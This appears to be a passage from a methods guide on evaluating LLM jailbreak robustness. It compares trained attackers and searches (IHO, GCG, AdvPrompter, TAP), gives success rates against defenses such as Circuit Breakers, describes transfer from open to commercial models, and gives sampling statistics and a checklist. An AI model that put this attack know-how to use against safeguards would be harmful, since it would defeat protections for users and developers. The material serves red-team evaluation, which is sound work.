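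IHO, which trains a new attacker for each target, avoids these ties. On the six targets that both IHO and GCG could attack, both methods rank the three undefended models as easier to break than the three defended ones, but they rank the defended ones in the opposite order. Out of 60 requests, IHO succeeded on 37 against Circuit Breakers, 34 against continuous adversarial training and 33 against latent adversarial training, while GCG succeeded on 0, 1 and 6. Neither ranking of the defended models is dependable, because IHO's three results are too close together to establish an order and GCG's objective is poorly suited to Circuit Breakers.

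Ranking models also requires using the same kind of attack on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built against the target itself, from transfer attacks, built against another model. If an evaluator trains an attacker on model A and then runs it on both A and B, the attack is direct for A but a transfer attack for B. B may look safer only because the attacker wasn't trained on it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

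An evaluator with dozens of models may not even want to run a cheap attack in full on each one. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a new model's success rate from other models that behave like it:

1. They send the same few prompts to every model and convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning.
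2. They place the models on a map where models with similar responses are close together.
3. They predict the new model's success rate from the known rates of its neighbors.
4. They average this prediction with the new model's own failure rate on the few prompts.

With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of the models, where random guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect method scores 1. But with 50 prompts, each model's own failure rate had 84% of the weight in the average, so most of the prediction came from ordinary sampling. The map mattered most with five prompts or fewer.

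Helm and colleagues predict success for a fixed list of prompts. A model that resists all of them may still fail against a search for new prompts, so their method is better suited to deciding which models to test first than which are safe.

### Tracking one model over time

Developers often want to know whether a new version is safer than the last. A low-compute attack can get the direction of change right but the size badly wrong. The current version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covers three Anthropic models and counts a success only if at least four of five judge models confirm it. One of its attacks rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique, and doesn't use the target's response. Another is the tree search TAP. Neither uses a trained attacker, but the comparison shows how the results of a low-compute method and a search can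 diverge.

| Target | One-shot persuasion | Tree search | Persuasion ÷ search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 0.35 |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 0.08 |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 0.87 |

The models rank in the same order under both attacks, with Fable 5 the most robust and its successor Fable 5.1 the least. But from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, persuasion's success rate rose 18-fold, while the tree search's rose only 1.7-fold. On Fable 5, the search succeeded about 12 times as often as persuasion. An evaluator who assumed the same ratio for Fable 5.1 would have multiplied persuasion's 7.63% success rate by 12 and predicted that the search would break about 91% of requests.

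Some of the change may come from the attacker. The researchers used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, and they also changed the model that guided the tree search. Both the attacker and the target therefore differ in the comparison with Fable 5.

Keeping the same attacker avoids that problem but creates another, because the target may have trained on its attacks. AdvPrompter became nearly useless against the two targets that Paulus and colleagues had hardened with its attacks, even on its own training requests and with six attempts:

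| Target | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Six attempts, before | Six attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 62.5% | 1.3% | 90.7% | 3.9% |

AdvPrompter should be at its strongest on these requests. The targets' scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so they still worked. But further training brought the attacker back to roughly a third of its original success, so measuring with the old attacker greatly overstated the improvement.

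One can separate changes in the target from changes in the attacker by running the old and new attackers on the same versions. Suppose the old attacker breaks 40% of requests on version 1 and 5% on version 2, and a new attacker trained against version 2 breaks 25% of requests on that version. Both the target and the attacker differ between the 40% and 25% results. If another new attacker, trained the same way against version 1, breaks 50%, the fair comparison is 50% with 25%, and exploitability seems to have halved, whereas the old attacker's results alone would have suggested an eightfold drop.

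The evaluator needs to keep old versions of the target available. If retraining is too expensive, an attacker that adapts during the test, such as GPT-Red, is a partial substitute. The evaluator still needs to check occasionally with an attacker that the target has never trained against.

### Reusing an attacker on a different target

Limbach and colleagues tested how well an IHO attacker trained on one model works on others, using requests it had not seen. The attacker did best on the model it was trained on but remained effective on models of similar robustness. Attackers trained on robust models also worked on other robust models, which suggests that different defenses share some weaknesses.

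Attackers transferred poorly between models of very different robustness. An attacker trained on an easily broken model failed against well-defended ones, probably because simple attacks had been enough during training. Attackers trained on well-defended models were also less successful on weak ones, apparently because they had learned ways around a defense that the weak models didn't have.

An attacker trained on a different model can sometimes beat one trained on the target. Limbach and colleagues attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider also runs a separate content filter. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B broke 92.5% of requests, and one trained on GLM-5.3-Flash broke 85.0%. The untrained inpainting attack broke 27.5%. The researchers suggest that the attacker trained on Qwen had more to learn from, because early attacks succeed more often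 on a weaker model.

If the test used the 40 held-out requests, as the percentages suggest, the two attackers succeeded on 37 and 34 of them. A difference of three requests could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training on an open model can be good enough than that it beats training on a closed one. Being good enough would still be useful to an evaluator, because training on a closed model takes thousands of queries and may get the evaluator's account suspended.

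The evaluator cannot tell in advance whether an old attacker will transfer to a new target. The best predictor is similar robustness between the old and new targets, but robustness is what the evaluator is trying to measure. A low success rate could mean that the model is strong or that the attacker is poorly matched to it. A few per-request searches can help distinguish the two.

### A two-stage estimate

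An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is robust has to account for the requests that the amortized attacker failed to break. Running per-request search on all of them may take too much compute, but searching on a random sample can be enough.

Suppose the cheap attacker breaks 300 of 1,000 requests. The evaluator picks 70 of the 700 survivors at random and runs a full search on each. The search breaks 14, or 20%. If it would break about 20% of all 700 survivors, that adds 140 requests, for a total of 440. The estimate is

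0.30 + 0.70 × (14 / 70) = 0.44.

The uncertainty comes from having searched only 70 of the survivors. Write c for the share that the cheap attacker broke, s for the share of the sample that the search broke, m for the size of the sample and M for the number of survivors. The standard error is

(1 − c) × √[ s(1 − s)/(m − 1) × (1 − m/M) ] ≈ 0.032,

so the 95% interval is 44%, give or take about 6 points. This is the uncertainty for these 1,000 requests. If they are themselves a random sample from a larger collection, the margin for the whole collection is about 7 points.

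At the 20.6 minutes per GCG search that Paulus and colleagues reported, 70 searches take 24 hours and 1,000 take 343 hours. The amortized attacker also makes the estimate more precise. If the evaluator ran 70 searches on a random sample of all 1,000 requests without it, a result near 44% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take about 190 searches.

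The amortized attacker's scores can narrow the interval a little more. Suppose 200 of the survivors were near misses, where the target gave a partly harmful answer, and 500 were clear refusals. The evaluator samples 20 near misses and 50 clear refusals, and the search breaks 10 and 4 of them. The estimate is still 44%, but the margin falls from 6.3 to 5.6 points. If the evaluator samples a larger share of the near misses, the estimate has to weight each group by its actual size, because otherwise the near misses, which are easier to break, would push it up.

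### When the search finds nothing

If the search breaks none of the 70 survivors, the estimate is 30%, but the true figure could be higher. If the search could break a share s of the survivors, it would fail on all 70 with probability (1 − s)⁷⁰. That probability falls to 5% when s is 4.2%. The 95% upper limit is therefore

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.042 ≈ 0.33.

A quick approximation to the 4.2% is 3 divided by the sample size, which statisticians call the rule of three.

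The amortized attacker saves the least work when the model is very robust. If it breaks nothing, the evaluator has to rely on per-request searches alone. By Kaur's calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 20.6 minutes each, 3,000 GCG searches would take 43 days. The amortized attacker is still worth running first, because a single confirmed success would disprove a claim that nothing in the set is breakable.

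Each search counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial rather than 100. Likewise, a failed GCG run that tests 256,000 suffixes on one request adds one failure to the count.

Similar requests also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 70 survivors came in groups of ten paraphrases and the results within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large. The margin in the first example would grow from about 6 points to about 9. Kaur recommends modeling this dependence directly and reporting the result alongside the ordinary interval.

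### What the search itself would miss

Both the 44% estimate and the 33% limit describe what the amortized attacker found plus what that particular search would have found if run on all the survivors. The true worst case could be much higher.

GCG, for example, had no successes in 60 requests against Circuit Breakers, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate there is about 5%. An evaluator who took this as a limit on any attacker's success rate would have been wrong by a factor of at least 12, because IHO succeeded 37 times in a wider attack space. Running GCG on more requests would not have revealed the mistake.

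A positive control, in which the evaluator runs the search on a case where an attack is known to exist, can show whether the search misses weaknesses. Kaur suggests using a reference model known to have the harmful capability. In a two-stage test, the 300 requests that the cheap attacker broke can serve as another control, provided that both methods use the same attack space. Suppose the search breaks 24 of 30 of these requests, so it finds about 80% of known weaknesses. If the same were true of the survivors, the 20% it broke would imply that 25% can be broken, and the total would be 47.5% instead of 44%. This is probably still too low, because the survivors are likely to be harder to break. If the search had broken only 5 of the 30, finding nothing among the survivors would be very weak evidence that they can't be broken.

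A search that breaks every model is a poor test because it can't distinguish weak models from acceptable ones. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack campaigns that each succeed against 90% of unacceptably weak models. One also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the other against 85%. If the first campaign fails, the odds that the model is weak drop by a factor of nine, compared with only 1.5 if the second fails. The success rate on weak models alone therefore doesn't show how reassuring a failure is.

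The choice of requests also limits the claim. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary user queries. Real attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks, but there seems to be no large public collection of them to check. A limit of 33% on benchmark requests therefore does not establish a limit for the requests a deployed model will receive.

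### Sampling corrections in published work

Survey statisticians call this design two-phase or double sampling. They measure everyone with a method that takes little effort, and a random subset with one that takes more. In published jailbreak tests, corrections of this kind seem to deal only with judge errors. Limbach and colleagues used a precision correction, and Beyer and colleagues had two people label 400 flagged responses for the same purpose in their study of repeated sampling.

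These corrections usually lower the measured success rate because they remove false successes, while a two-stage search raises it by adding successes the amortized attacker missed. An evaluator can apply both by having people check the flagged responses from each stage before calculating the estimate. No one appears to have published a red-teaming result that corrects an amortized attacker's success rate by running searches on a random sample of its failures.

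Researchers have also used small samples to decide where to spend the rest of the budget. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers an evaluator who has 100 to 1,000 queries from each of two attacker models, one of which costs 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other. The evaluator uses these samples to forecast which model would find the more effective query if it got the whole budget. In one case, the choice is between 50,000 queries from the cheaper model and 5,000 from the more expensive one.

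### A checklist

1. Write down the decision and the success rate that would change it before running any attack.
2. Fix the target version, its settings, the attack space, the requests and the number of attempts per request.
3. Run the cheap attacker and have people check its successes. If the confirmed ones already settle the decision, stop.
4. For a ranking, prepare the attacker in the same way for every model. Run searches on models that tie at zero or come out close together.
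5. For a new version of a model, find out whether it trained on the attacker's outputs. Train a new attacker if it did, and run both attackers on both versions.
6. For a robustness claim, search on a random sample of the survivors and on some requests that the cheap attacker broke. Include a second search method if the budget allows.
7. Report the counts from each stage, the interval or upper limit, and the name and budget of the search that the limit applies to.
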